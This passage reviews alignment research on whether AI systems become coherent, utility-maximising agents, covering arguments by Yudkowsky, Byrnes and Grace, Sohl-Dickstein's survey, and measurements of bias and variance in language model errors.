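Shah showed that a utility function over whole histories can fit any behaviour. Yudkowsky replied under Shah's post that this misses how the argument works in practice. He argued that almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that run in circles. Natural selection does the same to animals, he said, so they mostly behave as if they rank their desires.

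Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered that this argument combines two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that, if it does, greater competence will make it behave more like a consistent maximiser. The theorems support only the second. Byrnes accepts that there are good arguments for the first, including Yudkowsky's, since developers do train AI systems on results. But he thinks the main disagreement is about whether advanced AI will care about almost nothing except outcomes, and that people should argue about this directly.

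Byrnes gave the example of a pretend stock market in a school. The pupils want prices to show their favourite funny numbers and don't care how much pretend money they end up with, so they leave easy profits for others. A commenter replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, and consistent traders would then set the prices. This doesn't refute Byrnes's point. The market rewards consistency about money because traders need money to keep trading, but an agent's training rewards only what its developers measure.

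Grading outcomes also leaves some inconsistencies in place. If a courier is rewarded in training for parcels delivered and battery charge left, it will unlearn any circular swap that wastes charge. It won't unlearn a cycle among options that never appeared in training, or a goal that changes from building to building along a route that never varied. So Yudkowsky's argument gives a good reason to expect few wasteful cycles in familiar situations, but a weaker reason to expect the same goal in all of them.

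### A force of unknown strength

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that a pressure towards coherence can make some behaviours more likely than others, even if every behaviour is consistent with some utility function. This pressure can act in three ways: incoherent agents may want to reform themselves, their makers may want to reform them, and coherent rivals may outcompete them.

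In Grace's account, coherence depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on its behaviour. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off. Similarly, an assistant program might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and then save $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. Some utility function fits these choices. But if the program actually wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has paid an extra dollar for nothing and has a reason to change.

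Grace expects an agent that makes its preferences more consistent to remain much as it was, but with less internal conflict. If it used to be indifferent between a red ball and anything from 10 to 15 blue ones, it will more likely settle on valuing a red ball at 12 blue ones than start wanting an elaborate sequence of trades. It would also waste less, as a company does when it stops rotating among three chief executives with different plans.

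In one of Grace's examples, a creature values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days. These preferences aren't incoherent, so they give the creature no reason to adopt a fixed utility function. A trader could sell it a red ball for 14 blue ones on Tuesday and buy the ball back for 11 on Wednesday. But if the creature wanted to have a red ball on a Tuesday, it got what it paid for, like someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. An agent can therefore have a contextual utility function without its own preferences giving it any reason to change. The pressure may come from its owner instead. If the owner would refuse to pay 13 blue balls for a red one and the creature pays 15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better.

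Grace doesn't claim that these forces will succeed. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure on humans can't have been overwhelming. Machines may be easier to change. But the argument hardly applies to a system that has nothing like preferences, only tendencies to act.

### Are more capable systems more coherent?

The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tried to find out whether intelligence and coherence are correlated. He recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some listed 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, organisations and machine learning models. Five ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. He asked those ranking coherence, among other things, how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as "trying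 to optimize a single fixed utility function".

Within each group, the entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. But the people who ranked coherence often disagreed, perhaps because the question had several parts. Sohl-Dickstein points out that an intelligent creature's plans may be harder to understand and so look incoherent. A crow may pursue its goals as consistently as a sea anemone, even though its behaviour takes far more explaining. The rankings may therefore measure how briefly people can describe each entity's behaviour. He adds that a less coherent agent can still become more effective if its abilities grow faster than its coherence falls.

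Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave language models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors cancel out on average scores 1.

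Models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Longer reasoning often goes with harder questions, but the pattern also held when Hägele and colleagues compared a model's attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about as accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence, so a developer could remove some of it without changing the model. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

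Incoherence is hard to compare between models of different ability. In the programming tasks, a model either passes or fails each unit test. If it passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is therefore p. If a model improves from passing a test half the time to passing it nine times in ten, its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though it fails far less often. This can't explain the result for longer attempts, since their accuracy was similar, but it would affect a comparison between a weak model and a strong one.

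*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post, objects to drawing conclusions about goals from the ratio. A model with tiny errors could have a variance a thousand times its bias, but that would not be evidence against it pursuing goals its users would reject. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would also count as perfectly coherent.

These experiments mostly repeat the same question, which is the main difficulty in using them to decide between a fixed and a contextual utility function. A model with one fixed set of preferences and a lot of random noise would score as incoherent, while one that valued lives differently in an essay and in a video script would score as coherent if it answered consistently within each. Larger models show preference cycles less often, which is more direct evidence that capability brings consistency, but this evidence comes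 from choices made in a single setting.
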